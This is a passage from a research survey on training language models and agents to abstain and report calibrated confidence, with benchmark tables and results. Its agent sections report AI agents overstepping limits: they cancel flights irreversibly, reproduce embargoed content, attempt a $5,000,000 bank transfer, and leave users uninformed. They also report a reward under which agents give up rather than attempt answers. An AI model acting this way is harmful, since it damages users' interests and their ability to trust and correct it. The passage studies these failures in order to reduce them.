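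As a remedy, the paper proposes CalibSFT, a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each maths question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target of 0.5q + 0.5z, where q is the share of right answers to that question and z is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 30 times out of 50, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the targets reflect both the difficulty of the question and the quality of the response. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0% or 100%, the researchers then draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns the percentages from all of these responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones.

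The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on maths and tested it on other maths datasets and on eight unseen datasets of factual questions, reading comprehension and general reasoning. The table includes RLCR, DCPO and C3RL, another method that rewards confidence and accuracy together.

| Training | Maths: AUROC / ECE | Unseen datasets: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 / 0.34 | 0.66 / 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 / 0.14 | 0.61 / 0.25 |
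| RLCR | 0.82 / 0.14 | 0.69 / 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 / 0.09 | 0.71 / 0.18 |
| DCPO | 0.78 / 0.12 | 0.68 / 0.32 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.85 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.17 |
| C3RL | 0.68 / 0.28 | 0.62 / 0.48 |
| CalibSFT, then C3RL | 0.80 / 0.14 | 0.63 / 0.17 |

These results weaken the strongest form of the objection. The paper reports that ECE fell during RLCR training while AUROC did not rise, but in its final scores RLCR raised AUROC on maths from 0.72 to 0.82. Ma and colleagues also found that RLCR improved discrimination on maths, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.53 for ordinary reinforcement learning. A trade-off between calibration and discrimination does appear elsewhere in the table. C3RL lowered both ECE and AUROC on maths. The clearest case is supervised training alone, which nearly halved ECE on the unseen datasets but lowered AUROC there from 0.66 to 0.61.

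The objection is stronger for transfer than for maths. On the unseen datasets, RLCR alone raised AUROC by only about 0.04 and left ECE at 0.31. Separating the rewards for reasoning and confidence, as DCPO does, made no clear difference. Running CalibSFT before these methods cut their ECE to 0.18 or less but raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.05. A wider range of confidence percentages mainly lets the model lower its confidence when a whole dataset is hard. Across the eight unseen datasets, the correlation between RLCR's average confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.73 with CalibSFT, though eight datasets are few for a correlation.

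Supervised training doesn't always help the later stage. When Zhang and colleagues used R-Tuning before CalibraRL, the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that were correct fell from 69% to 60%, averaged over their three datasets. R-Tuning sorts questions into known and unknown, while CalibSFT spreads its targets over the whole range and keeps wrong reasoning out of the training. Either difference might explain the opposite results, as might the retrieved passages CalibraRL's models could consult. CalibSFT also avoided the loss of accuracy that Damani and colleagues saw after their 500-example warm-up. Accuracy on the unseen datasets was 45.7% when CalibSFT came before RLCR and 44.0% with RLCR alone.

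## Agents that should stop or doubt their own success

The rewards in the previous section each scored one answer to one question. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search, email or a payment system, and its mistakes can have effects outside the conversation.

An agent can abstain by declining a task that is impossible or leaves out something essential, or by stopping partway when a tool's output reveals a problem. It can also keep working but report a low chance of success, so that a person can take over. Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent should check that such a seat exists before it cancels anything. Several leading models cancelled first, found that they couldn't rebook, and then told the user so. An honest "I couldn't do it" would have been a good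 response in question answering, but here it comes too late because the flight has already been cancelled.

### Pairs of tasks, one to do and one to decline

The cancelled flight comes from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 sandboxes, which are simulated software environments with working tools. (This is not the Liu of *Metacognition in LLMs*.) The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change to the instruction, the tools or the contents of the environment. In the "act" version nothing is wrong. In the "abstain" version the change gives the agent a reason not to finish, so it should refuse or ask for clarification. Language models generated the tasks and sandboxes. Three people checked the same sample of 100 pairs, and each rated 94% to 98% of them well designed.

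The changes fall into eight scenarios. The accuracy figures are averages over 17 models, calculated from the published results for each one.

| What is wrong | When the agent can notice | Average paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No available tool can do the job | Before using any tool | 67% |
| A tool fails | While working | 56% |
| A risk comes to light | While working | 55% |
| A needed detail is missing | Before using any tool | 51% |
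| The request is ambiguous | Before using any tool | 39% |
| The action has high stakes | Before using any tool | 36% |
| The instructions contradict each other | Before using any tool | 33% |
| The evidence is contradictory | While working | 28% |

Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability a scores a(1 − a) on average, which is at most 25%.

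About half of the pairs require an action that changes something, such as sending an email. For these, a program checks whether the agent made the critical tool call, and GPT-5.4 judges whether its final message refuses. Both results must match the correct outcome. The other pairs call only for a report or an analysis, so GPT-5.4 alone scores them.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. The table's last column shows the paired accuracy expected if success on the two versions were unrelated.

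| Model | Act version right | Abstain version right | Paired accuracy | Product of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% | 47.6% |

The last two columns nearly match, so whether a model completes the act version of a task barely predicts whether it will decline the abstain version. The correlation between the two averaged −0.10 across the models. Liu and colleagues conclude that better task-solving alone won't teach agents when to stop.

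Some of this independence may come from the paired design. An agent that is too eager to act on one pair will pass the act version and fail the abstain version, which lowers the correlation even if the agent understands the task well. The comparison between generations of models is better evidence of independence. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by abstaining correctly more often (by 13 and 22 points), while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but abstained correctly less often. Kirichenko and colleagues had similarly found that in question answering, larger models were no better at abstaining.

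Liu and colleagues did no training of their own. They tested the models of spring 2026 on agent tasks as their developers had trained them, so the results don't show what abstention training adds. Opus 4.7 abstained correctly more often than the other leading models, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether training on unanswerable questions contributed to that.

### Noticing a problem and acting anyway

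Agents often had the information they needed to stop. In scenarios where the problem appears during the work, 74% of failures to abstain came after a tool had returned the evidence. GPT-5.4 quoted a "Confidential – Embargoed" label and then produced the protected content. Kirichenko and colleagues had also seen models express doubts in their written reasoning but leave them out of the final answer.

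Across all the abstain versions, the agents declined properly in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7%, they took the harmful action and didn't refuse. In 17.8%, they took no harmful action but didn't say that anything was wrong, so the user wouldn't know why the task was unfinished. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), the judge read the final message as a refusal, but the agent had nearly always taken the harmful action already.

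The agents were no more careful when an action would change the environment. On pairs where they had completed the act version, they declined the abstain version 57% of the time when the task would change the environment and 59% when it only involved providing information. Three models tried to send a $5,000,000 bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

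An agent's earlier statements may also affect whether it abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave search agents a possible answer to the question along with neutral evidence. When the answer appeared as a confident earlier statement by the assistant, Gemma abstained 32 points less often than with no suggested answer. When an insistent user asked the agent to confirm the answer, gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often. This second effect may come more from the request to confirm than from the pressure, because an agent that can't confirm a claim may say so, and the scoring counts that as abstention. Abstention training usually uses single questions with no earlier conversation, which don't prepare a model for either situation.

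### Search makes wrong answers more confident

Two groups have trained agents to report their confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first measured how tool use affects confidence without this training. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct: one answering directly, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained by reinforcement learning to use the tool well. The table gives their average confidence on questions that all three got wrong, so lower is better.

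| Version | Natural Questions, web search | HotpotQA, web search | MATH-500, running code | AIME 2024, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Prompted to use the tool | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Trained to use the tool | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Search raised the agent's confidence in its wrong answers, and code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search engine returns results whether or not they contain the answer, and the agent treats having searched as a reason for confidence. Code is only a partial remedy, since the trained agent's confidence in its wrong maths answers was still nearly 0.9, about as high as for wrong answers to factual questions without any tool.

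### A reward that keeps the agent trying

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with a reward for both correctness and calibration. They first used RLCR's reward, which made the agents much less accurate.

With that reward, an attempt with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of only 0.04 if the agent states its confidence accurately, barely more than the 0 for giving up. If the agent states 45% confidence instead, the attempt earns an average of 0.04 − 0.25² ≈ −0.02, so an agent that is still this overconfident does better by giving up.

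Their alternative separates the rewards for right and wrong answers. With z = 1 for a right answer, z = 0 for a wrong one, and c for the stated confidence, it is

$$R=z\,\bigl[1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-c)^2\bigr)\bigr]-(1-z)\,\beta_2c^2.$$

A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever the confidence. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the average reward works out as

$$p+\beta p^2-\beta(c-p)^2.$$

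The agent still earns the most by reporting the true chance as its percentage, unless β₁ and β₂ differ. The new term p makes hard questions worth attempting. At β = 1, the overconfident attempt in the example now earns 0.18.

The researchers tested transfer on SimpleQA-verified, 1,000 SimpleQA questions that they hadn't used in training, and reported accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
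|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 35% / 0.61 / 0.70 | 41% / 0.44 / 0.78 | 42% / 0.29 / 0.87 |
| RLCR | 21% / 0.03 / 0.98 | 24% / 0.05 / 0.94 | 33% / 0.04 / 0.97 |
| Separated rewards | 37% / 0.19 / 0.76 | 41% / 0.15 / 0.84 | 42% / 0.11 / 0.93 |

The separated rewards cut ECE by 63% to 68% relative to training for correctness, with almost no change in accuracy. AUROC rose by about 0.06 for every model, compared with an average gain of 0.085 on the two training datasets. About 70% of the AUROC gain therefore carried over to the new questions.

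RLCR's scores look far better, but the agents got them by giving up. For the 3B agent, the figures fit a model that states about 100% confidence on 24% of the questions, gets 89% of those right, and states 0% on the rest. The 7B agent's accuracy under RLCR rose from 61% to 65% on Natural Questions but fell from 41% to 24% on SimpleQA-verified, so giving up did much more harm on unfamiliar questions. Tan and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy with the same reward on HotpotQA when the model was given its passages and didn't have to search.

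Only the questions were new in this test, since the agents used the same search tool and 2018 copy of Wikipedia as in training. Xuan and colleagues also replaced this setup with a live web search service, which raised accuracy to between 70% and 85%. They report better calibration there too, but mixed results for discrimination. AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.82 for the 3B agent and fell from 0.83 to 0.77 for Qwen3 4B.

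Xuan and colleagues also describe their agents as generalising to maths, but for that experiment they trained a new agent with the same reward on tasks that involve running code. The result shows that the reward works for another tool, but it doesn't test whether confidence learned from search carries over to maths.

### Predicting failure step by step

An agent can write a correct search query and still give a wrong answer, or start with a sensible action and still fail its task. Hathidara (*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, 2026) therefore trained agents to predict the final outcome. The main environment was ALFWorld, a text world in which the agent does household chores by typing commands. At every step, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct chose an action and stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed.

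During training, the agent tried each task six times. Each step was labeled a success or failure based on the outcome of the whole attempt, and a Brier reward scored the agent's stated confidence against that label. The training also rewarded success itself and included a small extra term to stop the agent from always stating the same percentage.

The confidence stated at a step can appear to predict success because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because the step number itself predicts the outcome. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step usually belongs to a failure. In a first experiment on recorded attempts, training raised the AUROC of the stated confidence from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, but a formula that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79. After Hathidara removed what those two could explain, the trained confidence still had an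 AUROC of 0.63, up from 0.53 before training.

The next experiment trained the agent on its own live attempts and tested it on 128 held-out ALFWorld tasks. The "Format only" control rewarded the agent for completing tasks and stating a percentage, whatever its value. The last column gives the range over four versions of the calibration reward.

| Measure | Untrained | Format only | Calibration rewards |
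|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC, first step only | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64–0.70 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Success rate of the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

Most of the fall in ECE came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The rise in AUROC over the first three steps is better evidence that the agent learned to tell successful attempts from failed ones, because the step number doesn't predict success there. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

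The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, and this improvement appeared from the first step of a task. It didn't get better at telling a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task. The training could therefore help it decide whether to start a task, but had no measurable benefit for deciding when to stop partway. Even the help in deciding whether to start was limited: if the agent had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it would have succeeded on 36% of them before training and 35% to 36% afterwards.

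Several runs failed or were inconclusive.

- None of the ALFWorld runs met the criterion that Hathidara had fixed in advance, which was better discrimination between attempts at the same task in the first three steps.
- Three runs with proximal policy optimisation, on recorded attempts at the online shopping task WebShop, never learned to write the percentage in a readable form.
- In live training on WebShop, the agent succeeded on 0.9% of held-out attempts before training and 1.6% afterwards, too few to measure anything about its foresight.
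- A larger 14-billion-parameter agent gained 0.03 in AUROC, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Hathidara also reports transfer to TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, but there too the agent was trained afresh in the new environment. It got better at telling its own attempts apart in the first steps, but the format-only control did about as well over the first three, so the improvement can't be attributed to the calibration reward. No agent was trained in one environment and tested in another, and the held-out ALFWorld tasks came from the same text world as the training tasks.

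### From question answering to agent tasks

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model to abstain on question answering and then tested whether it abstains better in agent tasks. A simple test would compare a model's paired accuracy on AgentAbstain before and after training like that used in R-Tuning or Abstain-R1. Several experiments come close to this test but differ from it in an essential way.

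Thakur and colleagues' *Minecraft* test used models already tuned to abstain, but a search ran once before each answer, so the models never had to choose an action. Trust-Align 7B showed the same pattern as the 3B version. It correctly declined 90% of the unanswerable questions, up from 57% before its tuning, but attempted only 43% of the answerable ones, while every ordinary configuration attempted at least 79%. Some of its refusals probably occurred because it had learned to answer only from supplied documents, whereas this benchmark also accepted answers from memory. An agent could also refuse when it shouldn't, because it should often respond to missing information by searching further.

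*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) splits a search system into one model that searches and another that answers. The answering model can reply "unknown" during training but not during testing, so the main results can't show whether abstention carried over.

*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) does move from question answering to agent tasks, but the skill it trains is asking follow-up questions while gathering evidence. The trained model was then used in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, where it directed its questions to the company's records and never to the customer. The paper reports higher task success than for the same model with only a prompt. Part of the skill is knowing when to stop asking, which is related to abstention, but the model wasn't deciding whether the task should go ahead.

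The closest case for confidence leaves the agent unchanged. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a small separate predictor on agents' recorded attempts. Its 48 inputs summarise the probabilities the agent gave to its own words, such as how they changed between steps, how much they varied within a step, and what they were at the start and end. On GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks that require planning and tools, a version trained on several other datasets had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared.

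On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.66, compared with 0.03 for a predictor trained on the same dataset. AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the predictor had mostly learned that the agent usually fails on these questions.

One obstacle to training agents directly is that a recorded attempt doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had stopped. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (*Agents' Last Doubt*, 2026) got around this by copying the environment at 1,036 decision points and trying each permitted kind of action in its own copy. The agent could ask the user, search, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. They then trained a small controller on the 3,115 outcomes to choose the kind of action, penalising extra steps and unauthorised irreversible changes.

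Adding the controller raised Qwen3 4B's overall score on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, by up to 0.06, and the average score also rose for 8B and 14B agents. The gain depended heavily on how often the controller overrode the agent. The most reliable rule returned control to the agent once the controller had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. The controller's training data all came from ToolSandbox, so this result also doesn't show whether doubt learned from answering questions would help an agent decide when to ask.

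## Abstention and calibration in other languages

Nearly all the experiments so far trained and tested models in English. The facts are the same in another language, but the model has usually read far less text in that language and may be worse both at recalling a fact and at judging whether it has recalled it.

### Early evidence from multilingual classifiers

The first measurements predate multilingual chat models. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, used mBERT and XLM-R, two encoders, meaning models that read text but don't write it. They fine-tuned both on English examples of four classification tasks, then measured ECE in languages absent from the fine-tuning. They also correlated each language's ECE with three of its properties:

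- the amount of text in that language in the pretraining data, on a logarithmic scale
- the similarity of its syntax to English
- its sub-word overlap with English, which is the number of word fragments the two vocabularies share divided by the number in either

The table shows the results for XLM-R. A correlation near −1 means that ECE was higher in languages with less of the property.

| Task | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | Correlation with text / syntax / sub-words |
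|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.80 / −0.88 / −0.85 |
| Cause and effect | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.85 / −0.73 / −0.62 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.41 / −0.46 / −0.27 |
| Paraphrases | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.48 / −0.93 / −0.92 |

The correlations come from at most 15 languages per task, and only 6 for the reviews. The three properties also tend to be correlated with each other, so the table can't show which matters most. Swahili, the language with the least text, had the highest ECE for XLM-R on the first two tasks.

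Ahuja and colleagues then calibrated the models using only English data. They used label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than fully confident in the right label, and temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Together, these cut XLM-R's average expected calibration error (ECE) in the other languages from 0.13 to 0.05 on the first task and from 0.20 to 0.05 on the second. Adding examples from the target languages lowered it only slightly further, to 0.04. Calibration learned in English therefore carried over, but mainly by lowering the models' confidence overall, rather than by helping them separate right answers from wrong ones.

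In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) tested calibration on questions about a passage. They fine-tuned five models on the English SQuAD questions and tested them on the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell from 68% in English to 44% in the other languages, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.07 to 0.18.

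If the models were overconfident at every level, their average confidence was about 75% in English and 62% in the other languages, a drop of only about 13 points, while accuracy fell by 23. In Kamath and colleagues' experiment, BERT's confidence also dropped too little on unfamiliar English questions.

Training on several languages instead of only English improved calibration much more for mBERT than for mT5. With about 60,000 English training questions, mBERT had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 across the 12 languages. Spreading the same number of questions over English and five other languages lowered this to 0.06, and calibration improved even in languages without any translated examples. However, mBERT's ECE in English rose from 0.04 to 0.10. For mT5, which generates its answers, the average ECE fell only from 0.23 to 0.21.

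### Knowing less and signalling doubt worse

A model may give more wrong answers in another language because it knows less there, or because it knows as much but is worse at recognising or expressing its doubts. Suppose a model trained to abstain in English is asked 100 questions in English and then in Nepali. The two Nepali columns below each show one of these failures.

| | English | Nepali: knows less | Nepali: signals doubt worse |
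|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it would get right without abstaining | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, declined | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Questions it would get wrong | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, declined | 30 | 45 | 10 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 84% | 71% | 64% |
| Abstention recall | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| AUROC of the decision to answer | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Accuracy on answered questions falls in both the middle and last columns. Abstention recall and AUROC fall only in the last column, where the abstention training has failed to carry over. In the middle column the training has carried over fully, and the model correctly declines more often because it knows less. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that real models can have both problems at once, knowing less and failing to carry over the abstention training.

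### Feedback from related languages

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi et al., 2024) tests how well existing abstention methods work outside English. The same group wrote *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. They tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Aya-13B, an open model built to be multilingual, on MMLU and HellaSwag machine-translated into 26 languages, and grouped the languages by their share of pretraining data. The high-resource group has eight languages, including Russian, German and Chinese. The low-resource group has seven, all from South Asia: Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada.

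One study compared nine existing abstention methods. Some rely on confidence, either the model's word probabilities or a percentage it states. Others prompt the model to check its answer, compare several sampled answers, or use instruction tuning. The study measured abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model answers correctly or rightly abstains. With Aya-13B, the methods scored 8.4% lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and the largest drop was 20.5%, on HellaSwag.

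When asked in a low-resource language to state its confidence, a model often gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because a model whose confidence reflected its lack of knowledge would give a low number.

The group's own method works at answering time:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The model writes three paragraphs of feedback on whether its answer is correct, each in a different language related to the language of the question. For a Nepali question, these might be Hindi, Bengali and Marathi.
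3. The model reads the three paragraphs and judges its answer true or false. It abstains if it chooses false.

The researchers chose the languages by averaging six kinds of similarity, including syntax, geography, sounds and family history. They also tried writing all the feedback in the question's own language, in English, or in randomly chosen languages. The next table gives abstain accuracy on MMLU, in per cent.

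| Method | Aya-13B: high-resource / low-resource | GPT-4: high-resource / low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 61.3 / 48.6 | 43.2 / 48.7 |
| Instruction tuning | 53.9 / 40.4 | 78.9 / 47.3 |
| Feedback in the question's language | 51.2 / 55.1 | 72.8 / 61.3 |
| Feedback in English | 61.1 / 59.9 | 78.9 / 61.7 |
| Feedback in random languages | 54.0 / 58.3 | 69.8 / 63.1 |
| Feedback in related languages | 63.1 / 63.5 | 78.5 / 67.8 |

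In low-resource languages, feedback in related languages beat the best existing method by 4.9% on average over both models and datasets. The largest gain was 9.2%, or about 6 points, for GPT-4 on MMLU. This feedback made little difference in high-resource languages. Feedback in random languages did worse than feedback in related ones for both models.

These scores are still low for a yes-or-no decision, where random guessing would score 50%. A model can also score well by declining every question, as with Cheng and colleagues' truthful rate. A model that gets 35% of questions right in Telugu would score 65% by declining them all, which is higher than Aya-13B's average with related-language feedback.

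Another experiment gives better evidence about the second failure. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the questions but used Aya-13B to write the feedback. Abstain accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.5% in the low-resource languages but fell in the high-resource ones. GPT-4's answers hadn't changed, so its own feedback in the low-resource languages must have missed errors that Aya-13B, a smaller but more multilingual model, could help it catch.

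Feng and colleagues also checked whether a decision to abstain or answer in one language could serve for others. In a group of three related languages, 74.5% of abstentions overlapped between at least two, compared with 48.1% for three unrelated languages. The overlap was 70.5% for three high-resource languages and 48.4% for three low-resource ones. The researchers conclude that English-only abstention methods won't work for every language. Part of the mismatch may be correct, though, because a model that can recall a fact only in English should answer the question in English and decline it in Tamil.

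### Agreement and selective feedback

Two methods from 2025 also use several languages when the model answers. *MKA* (Duwal, 2025) translates a multiple-choice question into six other languages, asks the model each version and translates the answers back. It selects the answer most similar to the others, uses its average similarity to them as the confidence, and abstains if the confidence is below a cutoff. This is the familiar check for agreement between sampled answers, except that the answers come from translations of the question.

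Duwal tested the method on 200 MMLU questions in each of six languages. He reports gains of 71% for Bengali, 21% for Indonesian, 20% for Swahili and 15.5% for English, but losses of 25% for Yoruba and 12% for Japanese. He suggests that poor translation caused the loss for Yoruba.

The Bengali gain is much less impressive than it looks. The baseline is plain accuracy, while the method's score is

$$\text{share of right decisions}\times\text{share of questions answered},$$

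where right decisions include abstaining on questions the model would miss. A model with 15.5% accuracy, such as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Bengali, could raise its score to about 26% by declining a random 40% of the questions. The method reached 42% with that model, so random abstention doesn't explain everything, but the consensus answer may also be more accurate than the model's answer in Bengali alone. In addition, all five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The baseline for Bengali therefore probably missed some right answers, for example because of how the program matched them to the key.

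*CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that feedback is wrong. The model judges its answer several times without feedback and several times with it. If the judgements without feedback lean one way, and feedback shifts them by no more than the size of that lean, the system ignores the feedback. Otherwise it takes a majority vote over the judgements made with feedback across all the languages used. With GPT-4o, abstain accuracy averaged over eight languages was 73.8% on MMLU and 75.4% on HellaSwag, compared with 72.5% and 73.0% for Feng and colleagues' method. With ChatGPT on HellaSwag, an existing method that looks for conflicting answers did slightly better than CausalAbstain (59.5% against 58.3%).

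Neither method trains the model, and multilingual feedback doesn't either. The results show that other languages provide useful information about a model's errors, but they aren't evidence that abstention training in English carries over to those languages.

### Training in one language and testing in others

A limited search, up to October 2026, found no experiment that trained a chat model to abstain or state its confidence in one language and then tested that behaviour in others. Ahuja and colleagues ran a similar test using label smoothing, but on classifiers. The closest recent tests train a probe on a model's activations without changing the model itself.

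In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on French questions alone to predict whether an answer was right. They tested it in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their questions were open, which is closer to ordinary use than multiple choice, and came from MKQA, which has the same search-engine questions in every language, and from MMLU with the options removed. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which measures calibration in up to 122 languages, uses multiple-choice questions because the probability of the chosen option is then a clear measure of confidence.

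The table gives AUROC for Qwen3 8B, with MKQA first and MMLU second. The probe reads the activations at the end of the answer.

| Source of confidence | Spanish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on French | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.72 |
| Probe trained on the test language | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.79 |
| Untrained, probability of the answer's words | 0.81 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
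| Untrained, stated confidence | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.72 |

In Spanish, the French-trained probe did nearly as well as a Spanish-trained one, but on the Japanese MKQA questions it did much worse than a Japanese-trained one. Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones transfers less well to more distant languages, and that calibration depends more on whether the model is about equally accurate in both languages.

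The probe clearly works outside French, but it hardly improves on the untrained model's own word probabilities, which need no French training and do better than the probe in Japanese on both datasets. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.16 to 0.42 on these three languages, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for the word probabilities. This is weak evidence that the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a baseline that guessed "right" or "wrong" at random, at the model's rate of right answers in training, had an average ECE of about 0.05.

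Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, studied how models represent questions with false premises, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" They paired these with true-premise versions, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?", translated the pairs into seven languages, including Khmer and Lao, and trained probes to tell the two kinds apart. A probe trained on English activations from Qwen2.5 7B was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer, at the layer where transfer worked best.

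Much of that loss comes from a simple offset between languages. If μ is the average activation in a language, one can move a Khmer question's activations x towards the English ones with

$$x'=x+(\mu_{\text{English}}-\mu_{\text{Khmer}}).$$

This greatly improved transfer. Fitting a full linear map between translated pairs of questions nearly closed the gap, and fitting it requires no labels showing which premises are false. The models therefore appear to represent false premises similarly in each language, but at a different position in the activations. The result may not extend to well-formed questions that the model can't answer, which require a different skill.

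Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information when they answer. They asked the false-premise questions with and without a hint that the premise might be false, and measured the percentage answered correctly.

| Model | English | Vietnamese | Khmer | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, no hint → hint | 31 → 42 | 20 → 44 | 8 → 12 | 1 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, no hint → hint | 59 → 72 | 62 → 68 | 33 → 45 | 31 → 38 |

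In Vietnamese, the hint more than doubled the smaller model's score and brought it level with English. Much of its failure there seems to come from not acting on false premises it could detect. In Lao, the hint made almost no difference, so the smaller model probably lacks the knowledge or the command of Lao needed to answer correctly. However, every question in this test had a false premise, so a model that became suspicious of every question would also have improved.

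In the same work, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned models only to translate questions, for example from Khmer to English, without labeling which questions had answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the probes' average accuracy at the best layer by 2.3%, to 88%, and the gain extended to languages not used in the fine-tuning. The gain is in what a probe can read from the activations, and the researchers didn't measure whether the fine-tuned models declined more unanswerable questions in any language.

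A model that detects its uncertainty equally well in two languages may still express it differently. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) counted the expressions of certainty and doubt in GPT-4o's answers. In Mandarin, 80% of them strengthened the claim, compared with 42% in English, while in Japanese 59% weakened it. These differences broadly follow the languages' speech norms and don't show how often GPT-4o was right in each language. But native speakers relied too much on strongly worded answers in every language tested. A model that learned in English to say "I'm certain" only for the answers most likely to be right might therefore mislead readers in Mandarin, if its strong wording there is a matter of style.

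## Which properties of the training data change how far honesty carries

Most of the experiments so far kept the training data the same and changed the test. A few instead change one thing about the data, train again, and give every version of the model the same test. Two of these train abstention. The others train a model to admit that an earlier response was false or misleading, and some of them then test whether it also discloses a goal it was told to hide. Disclosing a hidden goal takes only willingness, because the goal is written in the model's prompt, whereas abstention requires the model to estimate what it doesn't know. Results for one behaviour may therefore not hold for the other.

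### Easy and hard unanswerable examples

A system that looks up documents often retrieves a passage on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer. Training a model to abstain in that case requires questions paired with unhelpful passages, and the easiest way to get them is to pair each question with a random passage. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchjedhieva (2024) tested what a model learns from such pairs. They fine-tuned two sizes of T5, an early Google language model, on data that another group had built this way from Natural Questions, with "unanswerable" as the target for each random pair.

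They then had ChatGPT write harder passages. One question asks who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, and the answer is Jack Gleeson. One passage praises the performance without naming the actor. Another describes Gleeson walking through Dublin after he retired from acting but doesn't mention the role. Neither passage answers the question, so the model should abstain on both. The table shows how often the larger T5 abstained.

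| Training data | Random passage | Passage about the question | Passage that mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions and random pairings | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| The same, plus unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

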